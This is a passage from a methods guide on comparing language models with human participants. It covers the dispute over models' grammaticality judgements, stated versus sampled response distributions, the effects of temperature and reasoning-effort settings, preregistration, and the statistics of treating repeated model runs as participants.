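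Dentella and colleagues object that randomness should affect only how a model words its answer, never whether the answer is true. That is a reasonable requirement for a product, but it doesn't show that a model whose answers vary has learned no grammar. The comparison with people is also uneven. Someone who sees a sentence ten times in nine minutes can remember and repeat the previous answer, and can notice what distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A model can do this only if the earlier questions are still in its context. So it means little that people became more consistent and accurate over the repetitions and the models did not.

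### The reply and the answer to it

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied in the same journal. They paired each sentence with a closely worded counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, forming what linguists call a *minimal pair*. They now tested whether davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The models did so almost every time for seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was nested clauses, on which people had also scored below chance, at 47%.

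The letter also reported that people accepted a sentence more often when its surprisal under the model was lower than its counterpart's (*r* = −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3). But half of the sentences were grammatical, and both people and models favoured those, so the two measures would correlate even if neither captured any finer differences.

Next, Hu's team gave models the exact prompt that people had seen, which asked for C or N. In the original study, people had chosen between two keys, while the models had answered in free text. With this prompt, the yes-bias disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues had not tested, scored higher than people.

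The letter also questioned the answer key. Of the people who judged sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", 43% accepted them, although the key marked them as ungrammatical. Another set of sentences used "themselves" for one person, and the people who judged those fell into two groups, one of which accepted everything. Some of the human "errors" were probably differences in how people speak.

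Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, argued that people and models now faced different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time whereas the models got credit for ranking two. Fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original study. They also argued that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best possible cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when the models were asked directly. They also found a dubious piece of scoring, in which Hu's team had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as the answer C.

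### Why no cut-off works

The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to want to say such a thing, as well as on whether it is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) worked this out formally in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, and it is why the argument about the cut-off is mistaken.

Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of a message, *ε* the chance of a grammatical error in expressing it, and *K* the number of equally likely errors. The grammatical sentence has a probability of about *P*(*m*)(1 − *ε*), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about *P*(*m*)(1 − *ε*)*ε*/*K*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *P*(*m*) and gives *K*/*ε*, so the comparison within a minimal pair depends only on the error.

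Suppose that *ε* is 0.01 and *K* is 10. Each grammatical sentence is then 1,000 times as likely as its ungrammatical partner. With one common and one rare message (invented figures, leaving out the factor 1 − *ε*), the probabilities are:

| | Grammatical | One error |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Rare message | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a quadrillion |

This model ranks both pairs correctly. But it gives the faulty version of the common message 1,000 times the probability of the correct version of the rare one, so no cut-off can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. In practice, GPT-2 likewise gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

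Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English, they pooled the sentences and measured how well a score separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for sentence length and word frequency. On minimal pairs, the same models chose correctly about 80% of the time. Even a model that had learned the grammar would therefore be expected to show the overlap that Leivada and colleagues found. These models may not have fully learned it, though, since they got about one pair in five wrong.

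### Who was right about what

Hu's side has the stronger argument about ability. The minimal pairs gave good evidence that davinci2 and davinci3 had most of the grammatical distinctions, and the prompted answers did not show that they lacked them. The objection to free-text answers was also sound, since changing the response format removed most of the yes-bias.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026), like Hu and Frank, regard an explicit judgement of grammar as an extra demand, because it lowers a model's score and because tracking grammaticality differs from reporting on it.

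Leivada and colleagues have the better case on behavioural equivalence. If the claim is that models judge sentences as people do, the judgement is the behaviour to compare, and removing it changes the question. People evidently can judge a sentence without seeing the other sentence in its pair. Davinci2 and davinci3 did badly even when they got the same prompt and the same two options as people. GPT-4 scored higher, but its score does not support the claim either. GPT-4 agreed with the answer key more than people did, which is evidence of ability, and on the disputed sentences agreeing with the key means disagreeing with many speakers. Hu's team went further than their evidence when they used the phrase "human-like".

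The complaint about "Karen C" is also fair, though it concerns few replies. The same problem affects any free-text answers and some forced choices. Researchers can limit it by writing the coding rules before seeing the answers, applying the same rules to people and models, and reporting how many replies fit no category.

### Stated and sampled distributions

When people disagree about a question, a researcher may want to know whether a model reproduces the whole spread of their answers. The researcher can put the question to the model many times and count its answers, or ask it what percentage of people would give each answer.

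Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first told models the probability that a coin would come up heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities that the models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from those in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

They then asked five models how particular groups, such as Democrats or Republicans, would answer survey questions or rate books. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the real ones. If people divide 60, 30 and 10% among three options and the model says 50, 30 and 20%, the error is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. GPT-4's average errors were:

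| How GPT-4 expressed the distribution | Average error |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| A sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 |
| For comparison: equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

Reading the probabilities was less accurate than assuming every option was equally popular, mainly because the model put nearly all its probability on one or two options. When Meister and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's probabilities to make them more even, the error fell to 0.273, so they did contain useful information about the group. The same correction did little for Llama 3.

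Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in CogGym with a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put each question to the model in ten separate runs. They also used a second prompt that told it to estimate how a group of people would respond, rather than answer as one participant. They scored each distribution's distance from the human one on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On text experiments, the median distance was 0.11 for the distributions the model stated and 0.29 for those sampled from the ten runs. The gap was smaller on images (0.14 against 0.29) and on video (0.23 against 0.34). For comparison, a distribution that gave every text answer an equal chance averaged 0.28, and one half of the human sample was 0.05 from the other.

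Some of the gap comes from sampling error. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the model's distribution, even if it matches the human one perfectly, whereas a stated percentage has no sampling error. In Meister's study, 30 draws from the true human distribution would have differed from it by 0.115 on average. But Wu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the model's tendency to repeat the same answer across runs.

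The two methods also measure different things. Repeated runs show how the model answers the test and how much its answers vary, while a stated distribution shows how it predicts people would answer. These can differ, just as a pollster who knows that a town is split 60 to 40 may still vote the same way every time.

In one CogGym item, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35, produced by an unknown program, and judged whether the program was likely to produce 41. Two of the 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten of their runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. A model that always says yes could still correctly estimate that most people would say no, so its stated distribution could closely match people's answers even though its own answers differed from most of theirs.

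A claim that a model behaves like people should therefore be based on its sampled answers. A researcher who only wants a good estimate of public opinion can use the percentages the model states, and can draw simulated respondents from them with ordinary software, as Meister and colleagues suggest. Such an estimate should be compared with people's guesses about how others will answer. Meister and colleagues collected such guesses for two of their three sets of questions. The average error was 0.250 for people and 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages, so GPT-4 was somewhat better at this task, which people are known to do poorly.

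## Setting the temperature and other model options

A model's sampled answers depend on the sampling settings, the best known of which is temperature. In the studies described above, Binz and Schulz set it to zero, and Dentella and colleagues left it at the default. These two choices can produce very different data from the same probabilities.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

Before each token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, give in this form:

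P(option *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. Each option's probability is proportional to exp(score/*T*). At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. At *T* = 0 it would divide by zero, so the software takes the option with the highest score.

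When a model chooses between two options, changing the temperature from 1 to *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.10, so the odds are 9 to 1. At *T* = 2 the odds become √9, or 3 to 1, and the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. At *T* = 0.5 the odds become 9², or 81 to 1, and the probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01.

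Suppose that people divide 0.60/0.40 on this item, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The model will divide the same way at *T* = ln 9 / ln 1.5, or about 5.4. On a second item people also divide 0.60/0.40, but the model starts from 0.999/0.001, so the temperature has to be ln 999 / ln 1.5, or about 17.

| Temperature | Probability of A, first item | Probability of A, second item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | above 0.999 |
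| 1 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| 5.4 | 0.600 | 0.782 |
| 17 | 0.532 | 0.600 |

No single temperature fits both items. If most people had chosen B, no temperature would fit either item, because raising the temperature moves the model towards an even split but never past it.

These figures hold only if A and B are the only options, but a model can continue with any token in its vocabulary. In the earlier example, A has a probability of 0.70, B 0.25 and everything else 0.05. If 50,000 other tokens share that 0.05 equally, then at *T* = 2 A's probability falls below 0.02, and about 97% of replies begin with one of the other tokens. In a real model a few tokens hold most of the remainder, so A's probability falls more slowly as the temperature rises, but the same shift towards unlikely tokens makes text incoherent at high temperatures.

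A researcher who can read the token probabilities can avoid sampling invalid answers by applying the temperature formula to the permitted answers alone. Otherwise, most software offers cut-offs that discard unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the *k* most likely tokens, *top-p* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and *min-p* keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. These cut-offs also distort the response distribution. With top-p at 0.8, a model that gives A a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.10 will never answer B.

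### Why a longer answer can change

Temperature divides every token's score by the same positive number, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the most likely token at any given point stays the same. But temperature can change which answer is most likely if the model writes something else first.

Suppose a model begins its reply with one of two lines of reasoning (all figures invented). It starts on the first with probability 0.55 and then answers A 60% of the time and B otherwise. It starts on the second with probability 0.45 and then answers A 10% of the time and B otherwise. For simplicity, one token determines the line of reasoning and another determines the answer. At *T* = 1, the probability of A is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.375, so most replies are B. At *T* = 0, the software picks the most likely token at each step, so every reply starts on the first line of reasoning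 and answers A.

| Temperature | Replies that answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0 | 100% |

Two researchers could run the same model at different temperatures and correctly report different results, one that it chooses A and the other that it usually chooses B. If the answer is a single token, a researcher who has the probabilities can calculate the result at every temperature without running the model again. When the model writes several sentences of reasoning before it answers, the only practical way to find the result at each temperature is to run the model at that temperature.

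### Zero

Researchers have not settled on a standard temperature. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments. For OpenAI's GPT models, three used a temperature of 0, five used 1 and one used 0.7. Two tried several values and found no significant differences.

The argument for a temperature of zero is that it removes the randomness of sampling, so any difference between two answers must come from the prompts. This suits a study like *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers wrote 1,152 descriptions of imaginary patients and asked ten model configurations for a diagnosis. Matched descriptions had identical symptoms and differed only in a detail such as the patient's race or income. Renze and Guven also recommend zero for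 problem-solving, since it makes results easier to reproduce.

At temperature zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so the data don't show how probable that answer was. In a choice between A and B, a model that gives A a probability of 0.51 produces the same data as one that gives it 0.99. If a change of wording lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.55, a study at temperature zero will find no effect. If another change lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, the study will find an effect of 100 percentage points. Temperature zero is therefore a poor choice for testing how closely a model's answers resemble those of a divided group of people.

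A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies either, at least on hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can vary with traffic over the day, and it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers inside the model. The resulting differences in the tokens' scores are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from that token.

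McCalla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 because several providers do not guarantee identical replies at zero. To check whether this affected the diagnoses, they gave 192 of the descriptions to eight of the configurations at both 0 and 0.1. The diagnoses agreed in 97.5% of the 1,536 comparisons. However, half of these descriptions were clear cases of anorexia, which the models diagnosed almost unanimously. Nearly all the disagreements must therefore have been in the ambiguous half, where agreement was about 95%. Running the models twice at zero would have shown how many of these disagreements would have occurred without the change in temperature.

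### The provider's default

The default temperature is a sensible choice for studying a product, because most users encounter it, but it is a weaker choice for comparing models. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues found defaults of 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for a Qwen model, 0.6 for a Llama model and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. If all four gave A an underlying probability of 0.90, GPT-4o would answer A 90% of the time, Qwen 96%, Llama 97% and DeepSeek more than 99.9%. DeepSeek's answers would look far more consistent than GPT-4o's, although the underlying probabilities were identical. Defaults also change between versions. Renze and Guven note that OpenAI's default was 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and 1 for GPT-4, and that the company never explained either number.

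For comparing response distributions, *T* = 1 without cut-offs is better justified than any default that differs from it, because it is the only setting that samples from the probabilities the model computed.

### A range of values, or a fitted one

Running the study at several temperatures shows whether the conclusion depends on the temperature chosen. It multiplies the number of model runs, and it helps only if the researcher reports the results at every temperature, not just the one that gave the closest match to the human data.

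A researcher can also choose the temperature that brings the model closest to people. Psychologists do something similar when they fit a mathematical model of choice to human data, since many such models contain the same formula with an adjustable temperature. But the resulting match will partly reflect the fitting. To guard against this, Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, used half of their human respondents to choose the temperature and kept the other half for evaluation. They had trained two small open-weight models to answer personality questionnaires as people with given trait scores would. They tried nine temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2 and chose the one at which the mean and standard deviation of each question's answers came closest to the human values.

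The best temperature averaged between 1.12 and 1.20. In three of the four combinations of model and questionnaire it was 1.20, the highest value Milano and Marocco tried, and the match was still improving there, so the true optimum may be higher. On the reserved half, they examined the *factor structure*, meaning which questions people tend to answer alike. They compared the models' structure with the human one using a coefficient that equals 1 for a perfect match. Moving from *T* = 1 to the fitted temperature changed this coefficient by at most 0.016.

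This is good evidence that the factor structure did not depend on a lucky choice of temperature. It is weaker evidence for the fitted temperature itself, because the mismatch in means and standard deviations that they report comes from the half they used for fitting. A harder problem is that both halves answered the same questions. Different items can need very different temperatures, so a value that works for new people may fail on new questions. A researcher who wants to use a fitted temperature more widely should hold back some items as well as some people.

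### What temperature does to average results

Temperature changes how widely a model's answers spread but often has little effect on their average. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how closely related pairs of words were, such as "cow" and "goat". Eight people had already rated all 2,211 possible pairs of 67 words. Ogg and colleagues ran each model as 24 simulated participants, averaged the ratings for each pair, and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and the human ones.

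| Temperature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.451 | 0.687 |
| 0.7 | 0.464 | 0.692 |
| 1.0 | 0.456 | 0.696 |
| 1.5 | 0.454 | 0.699 |

A higher temperature makes individual ratings vary more, but averaging 24 of them removes most of that variation, and a rank correlation doesn't change if the pairs stay in the same order. Other choices mattered more than temperature. The original prompts gave each simulated participant a name, such as "Ms. Olson". Removing the names raised GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.456 to 0.521, an increase five times the largest difference in correlation between temperatures.

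Personality scores show the same pattern. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a 44-item questionnaire at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and the average scores hardly changed. On this basis they chose 0.7 for the rest of the study, in which the models played repeated games where each player can cooperate or betray the other. A questionnaire is a weak test of that choice, because one unusual move in a repeated game can change every later round.

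Accuracy on tests is also fairly stable over a limited range of temperatures. Renze and Guven gave nine models 100 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and found no significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. They also tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures, and its accuracy fell to zero at around 1.6, by which point its text was incoherent. Their statistical test treated each temperature as if it had its own set of questions, which makes small changes hard to detect, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

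Accuracy stayed stable across temperatures because the models got most questions either right or wrong nearly every time. In a larger test of GPT-3.5, accuracy on individual questions did change between zero and the higher temperatures on two exams, one in mathematics and one in analytical reasoning, although the average stayed about the same. Suppose a model answers with a single token and, at *T* = 1, gets one question right in 70% of runs and another in 30%. At zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. The average is 50% at both temperatures, but if people also score 70% and 30%, the model matches them perfectly at *T* = 1 and misses by 30 points on each question at zero. A stable average is therefore weak evidence of stable agreement on individual questions.

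### When temperature decides the result

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) found that changing the temperature could change whether a finding replicated. They gave models nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, and counted a finding as replicated if the model showed a significant effect in the same direction as people (*p* < 0.01). They ran one model, Qwen-32B, at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0, each combined with various cut-offs, for a total of 144 settings and more than four million requests. For most of the experiments, the replication rate was similar at all temperatures. It varied in three, and a fourth, on queues, replicated only at temperatures above the default.

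In the queue experiment, buyers see how long they would have to wait for a product and decide whether to buy it. In one condition nobody knows how good the product is, and in the other some buyers do. When some buyers know, a short wait suggests low quality, as an empty restaurant does, so uninformed buyers should buy less often. Qwen-32B's uninformed buyers bought nearly every time when the wait was short, whether or not informed buyers were present.

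The formula suggests one way a higher temperature could reveal an effect here. Suppose a single token decides each purchase, and at *T* = 1 the model buys with a probability of 0.999 in one condition and 0.99 in the other. Both probabilities are so close to 1 that they differ by less than one percentage point, and an experiment of ordinary size would miss the difference. At *T* = 4 the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.76, a difference of nine points. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the real task was more complicated, because a higher temperature also made the informed buyers less predictable and so changed the queues.

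Another weakness of the high-temperature results is that they come only from completed runs. Above 1.5, the model often failed to give usable answers, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the whole run if a request failed three times. Qwen-32B also needed different temperatures in different experiments to match the human data as closely as a larger model did: 3.0 in an experiment on contracts and 3.5 or 4.0 in one on auctions. A researcher who had tuned the temperature on the first experiment would have chosen the wrong value for the second.

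### Models that reason before they answer

Some newer models, including GPT-5 according to Sakai and colleagues, give the researcher no useful control over temperature. GPT-5 works through a problem before replying, and the researcher instead sets how much of this work it does, called its *reasoning effort*. The levels were minimal, low, medium and high. Providers change these controls from one version to the next, so a researcher has to check the documentation for the exact version and confirm with a few trial runs that a setting has any effect.

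Temperature changes how the software draws from a given set of probabilities, but reasoning effort changes the probabilities themselves, because reasoning adds text before the answer. It can therefore shift the average as well as the spread, and even change which answer is most likely.

Sakai and colleagues saw little of this in their personality questionnaire, where GPT-5's average scores stayed much the same at all four levels. But rating oneself on a statement such as "is talkative" takes little reasoning. Reasoning is more likely to affect answers on a task with a correct solution, as illustrated by an ordering experiment that Zhang and colleagues gave to Llama 70B. The model ran a shop for 25 days and decided each morning how much to stock. Daily demand was the total of three dice. In one condition the shopkeeper paid for the stock, and in the other the customers financed it in advance.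 People order more in the first condition, although the profits are the same in both.

| Average daily order | Shopkeeper pays | Customers pay in advance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering as usual | 9.20 | 7.93 | 1.26 |
| Told to explain its reasoning first | 9.96 | 9.51 | 0.45 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that reasoning brought the average orders closer to people's and preserved the direction of the effect. It also cut the effect by almost two thirds. Both averages moved towards 10, an order that maximises expected profit, and who pays first should not affect the answer of a model that solves the problem correctly. The study put the instruction to reason in the prompt and did not test a built-in effort setting, but both work by adding text before the answer.

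The right level of reasoning effort depends on the claim. The highest level is fair for showing that a model has an ability. For behavioural equivalence, no level is obviously right, just as no token limit is known to match a human deadline, so it is safest to run the lowest and highest levels and report both. It would also be unwise to compare GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7 with GPT-5 at minimal effort and attribute the whole difference in results to the newer model, because the settings differ too.

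### How many defensible settings there are

Each of these choices has several reasonable answers, which gives researchers a great deal of freedom. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much that freedom matters when models stand in for human participants. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one comparing their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26.

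Cummins simulated the same 85 people with nine models. Five models ran at four temperatures each and the other four at two levels of reasoning effort each, making 28 combinations. Cummins ran each combination with three amounts of demographic information about the person and three ways of presenting the questions: all together, one questionnaire at a time or one question at a time. That gives 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations, most of which a researcher could defend to a referee.

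The simulated correlation between the two questionnaires ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so one researcher could have reported a moderate negative relationship and another a strong positive one. The closest estimate to the human value, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. With everything else the same, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Some of this variation is sampling error, because a correlation based on 85 people is imprecise. If every configuration had a true correlation of 0.21, the average, chance alone would be expected to spread about 230 samples of 85 from roughly −0.10 to 0.48. The observed range is clearly wider, so the settings did matter, but by less than the extremes suggest. Across the four temperatures, the correlation falls, rises and falls again as the temperature goes up, and chance could easily produce a gap as large as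 the one between 0.24 and 0.00. Running each configuration several times would have separated the effect of the settings from sampling error.

Cummins also found that no configuration was best at everything. How closely a configuration matched the spread of scores on one questionnaire hardly predicted how closely it matched the spread on the other (*r* = 0.12), so researchers cannot assume that settings tuned on one measure will suit another. Checking a setting on one model also does not show how it will affect others. Wang and colleagues asked four models to make 25 decisions about dividing a budget. Putting all 25 in one prompt, instead of asking for them one at a time, made the Llama and Qwen models less consistent in their choices but had no such effect on GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

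The same freedom can bias any comparison between a model and people. A researcher who tries 20 settings can make the model look human by reporting only the closest match, or alien by reporting only the worst. This can happen without dishonesty, because it is easy to believe that the setting that gave the expected result was the sensible one all along.

### What to fix and record in advance

Cummins recommends two remedies that psychologists already use. In *preregistration*, researchers publish a dated plan before they collect the main data. A *specification curve* plots the results from every reasonable configuration in order of size and marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see whether the result holds across all of them or only, say, for one model.

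Some trial runs are unavoidable, because a researcher has to find out whether a model understands the task and answers in the right format. The plan should say which configurations the researcher tried and rejected, and the trial runs should use different items from the main study. It should also fix:

- the exact version of each model, the provider and the dates of the runs
- the temperature, any cut-offs, the reasoning effort and the maximum length of a reply
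- the complete prompt, including any general instructions that precede the task, and whether each item gets a fresh session
- what counts as an invalid reply, how many times to ask again and when to drop a run
- the one configuration that will provide the main result, and the others that will show how far it depends on the settings

The rule for invalid replies is easy to forget. Only four of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported the number of invalid replies. Discarding these replies can change the results, particularly at high temperatures, where the remaining replies may not be typical. The maximum reply length matters for a similar reason. McCalla and colleagues limited most of their models to 50 tokens but allowed 2,000 for one that reasons before answering, because a 50-token limit would have cut it off before it reached a diagnosis.

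Even careful records don't let researchers rerun a model that its provider has retired. McCalla and colleagues collected most of their data in October 2025. They later found that their program had set the wrong temperature for the two Claude models, and they ran those again in February 2026. By the time they compared temperatures of 0 and 0.1, the provider had retired both versions, so the comparison covers only eight of the ten configurations. They had also requested one of the Mistral models under a name ending in "latest", which the provider can attach to a new version at any time, so a later request under that name may not reach the same model.

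A researcher using hosted models should therefore request a dated version, run the checks on temperature and other settings at the same time as the main study, and save every reply in full, along with the probabilities if the provider returns them. Including at least one open-weight model also helps, because anyone with a copy of its files can still run it after the hosted versions have gone.

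## Deciding how many model runs and how many people

Once the settings are fixed, a researcher can run a model 100 times in a few minutes for very little money. Recruiting 100 people takes longer and costs more. Both produce 100 rows of data, but that is not enough reason to analyse the rows in the same way.

People differ in upbringing, education, ability and mood, so researchers can use the spread of 100 people's answers to estimate how far the average of another 100 might differ. But 100 runs of one model share the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), the same training data and usually the same prompt, so their answers differ almost entirely because the software picks tokens at random. Frank compares such runs to 100 measurements of one person. Researchers can use their spread to estimate how another 100 runs of that model would turn out, but not how another model would answer.

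The *unit of analysis* is whatever a researcher counts as one independent observation. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes it from the unit of observation, which is a single response to a single item in a single session. If a researcher averages 20 runs from each of several models and compares the averages, each model has 20 observations but counts as one unit of analysis. Treating single responses as separate participants is called *pseudoreplication*. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 responses as 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

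### Runs as participants

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared 115 people with 240 separate instances of each of four models. Each person or instance read 16 cases, drawn from four scenarios, and judged whether a character had broken a rule, such as a ban on dogs in a restaurant. Depending on the case, the character had violated the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. Some participants and instances saw published cases, and the rest saw new ones written for the study.

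The regression included a separate effect for each person or instance, because answers from the same source tend to be alike. This is standard for people, but for a model it treats 240 sessions as 240 individuals. The wording of the rule mattered slightly less in the new cases than in the published ones, both for people (p = .036) and for every model (p < .001). The models' smaller p-values partly reflect the larger number of instances and the smaller variation between them. They are not better evidence that new cases in general have this effect, because all the results rest on the same four scenarios. The result might have changed if someone had rewritten the dog story differently, and even 24,000 instances could not show whether it would.

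Other researchers match the number of runs to the number of people, as Cummins did by simulating the same 85 people who filled in the questionnaires. If runs vary as much as people do, matching makes the two averages equally precise for a fixed set of items. It also helps when comparing statistics that depend on sample size, such as the range of the answers.

Runs of a model often vary less than people do. In Nunes and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the ratings for a case averaged 1.16 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o. The precision of an average depends on the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, so about a quarter as many GPT-4o runs as people would have given equal precision. But the runs are not a sample of different individuals, however many there are.

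### A worked example

In an invented example, a model answers 40 items 100 times each and gets 85% right. One hundred people answer the same items and average 80%, with a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average) of 1.2 percentage points.

If the model's 4,000 answers were independent, their average would have a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/4,000) = 0.0056. The standard error of the difference between model and people would be √(0.0056² + 0.012²) = 0.013. The difference of 0.05 is 3.8 times this standard error (*z* = 3.8). Researchers usually call a difference significant when *z* is above about 2, so the model would look clearly better.

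However, answers to the same item tend to agree. Let *r* be the correlation between two answers to the same item. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different items, and 1 if the model always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. Suppose *r* is 0.9. With *m* answers per item, the *design effect* is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r* = 1 + 99 × 0.9 ≈ 90.

Dividing 4,000 by 90 gives an *effective sample size* of 44, so the 4,000 answers carry about as much information about the model's ability on items of this kind as 44 independent answers would. The standard error rises to √(0.85 × 0.15/44) = 0.054 and *z* falls to 0.9, so the data no longer provide evidence that the model is better.

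This simplified calculation treats the 40 items as a random sample from a larger set. A new set of items would change the human average too, but the human standard error of 0.012 covers only the choice of people. The calculation also assumes a single prompt and a fresh session for every answer. If the model answered all 40 items in one session, earlier answers could influence later ones. Most importantly, the calculation does not account for the people and the model answering the same items.

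If the researcher cares only about these 40 items, the only uncertainty comes from variation between answers to the same item, which is a tenth of the total variance when *r* is 0.9. The model's standard error is then √(0.1 × 0.85 × 0.15/4,000) = 0.0018, and *z* is 4.1. The original standard error of 0.0056 was therefore too large for a conclusion about these items and much too small for one about new items.

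### Pairing items and using a mixed model

For a conclusion about new items, it is better to subtract the people's score from the model's on each item and then average the 40 differences. An item that is hard for both lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes much of that shared effect.

When *r* is 0.9, the model's scores on individual items have a standard deviation of about 0.34. Suppose people's item scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and correlate with the model's at 0.8. The differences between the model's and people's scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.34² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.34 × 0.20) = 0.22, so the average difference has a standard error of 0.034. Including the uncertainty from sampling people raises this to about 0.036.

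| Method | Standard error of the difference | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about these 40 items only | 0.012 | 4.1 |
| All 4,000 answers counted as independent | 0.013 | 3.8 |
| New items, using the design effect | 0.055 | 0.9 |
| New items, paired | 0.036 | 1.4 |

If the two sets of scores had been uncorrelated, the paired *z* would have been 0.8. Pairing helps most when the same items are hard for both people and the model.

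A *mixed model* extends this approach. Despite its name, it is a form of regression and has nothing to do with language models. It estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. For a comparison between people and language models, it can take this form:

*y* = *α* + *βM* + *u* + *w* + *vM* + *e*

Here *y* is the score of one respondent on one item, *M* is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person, and *β* is the average gap between models and people. The other terms are the respondent's general level (*u*), the item's difficulty (*w*), the extra gap on that item (*v*) and the remaining variation (*e*). For right-or-wrong answers, the same terms predict the log odds of a correct answer. The effects are *crossed*, because each respondent answers many items and many respondents answer each item.

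The term *v* is easy to leave out. Without it, the regression treats the gap as the same on every item, and many runs will again make the standard error far too small. Lin recommends crossed effects for sessions and items, with additional terms like *v* when the same items appear in both conditions. If a study includes only one language model, no regression can separate *β* from *u*, so the gap could be typical of language models or peculiar to that one.

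*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much items can matter. The study gave ChatGPT and a smaller model, Vicuna, 12 language experiments, with 1,000 runs of each item. In one, ChatGPT judged whether each of 20 invented words named a round or a spiky shape. It answered "round" 79% of the time for words that sound round to people, such as "maluma", and 49% for words that sound spiky, such as "takete". This difference in log odds would have a standard error of about 0.03 if the 20,000 answers were independent. The reported standard error was 0.34, which suggests that the analysis allowed for differences between words.

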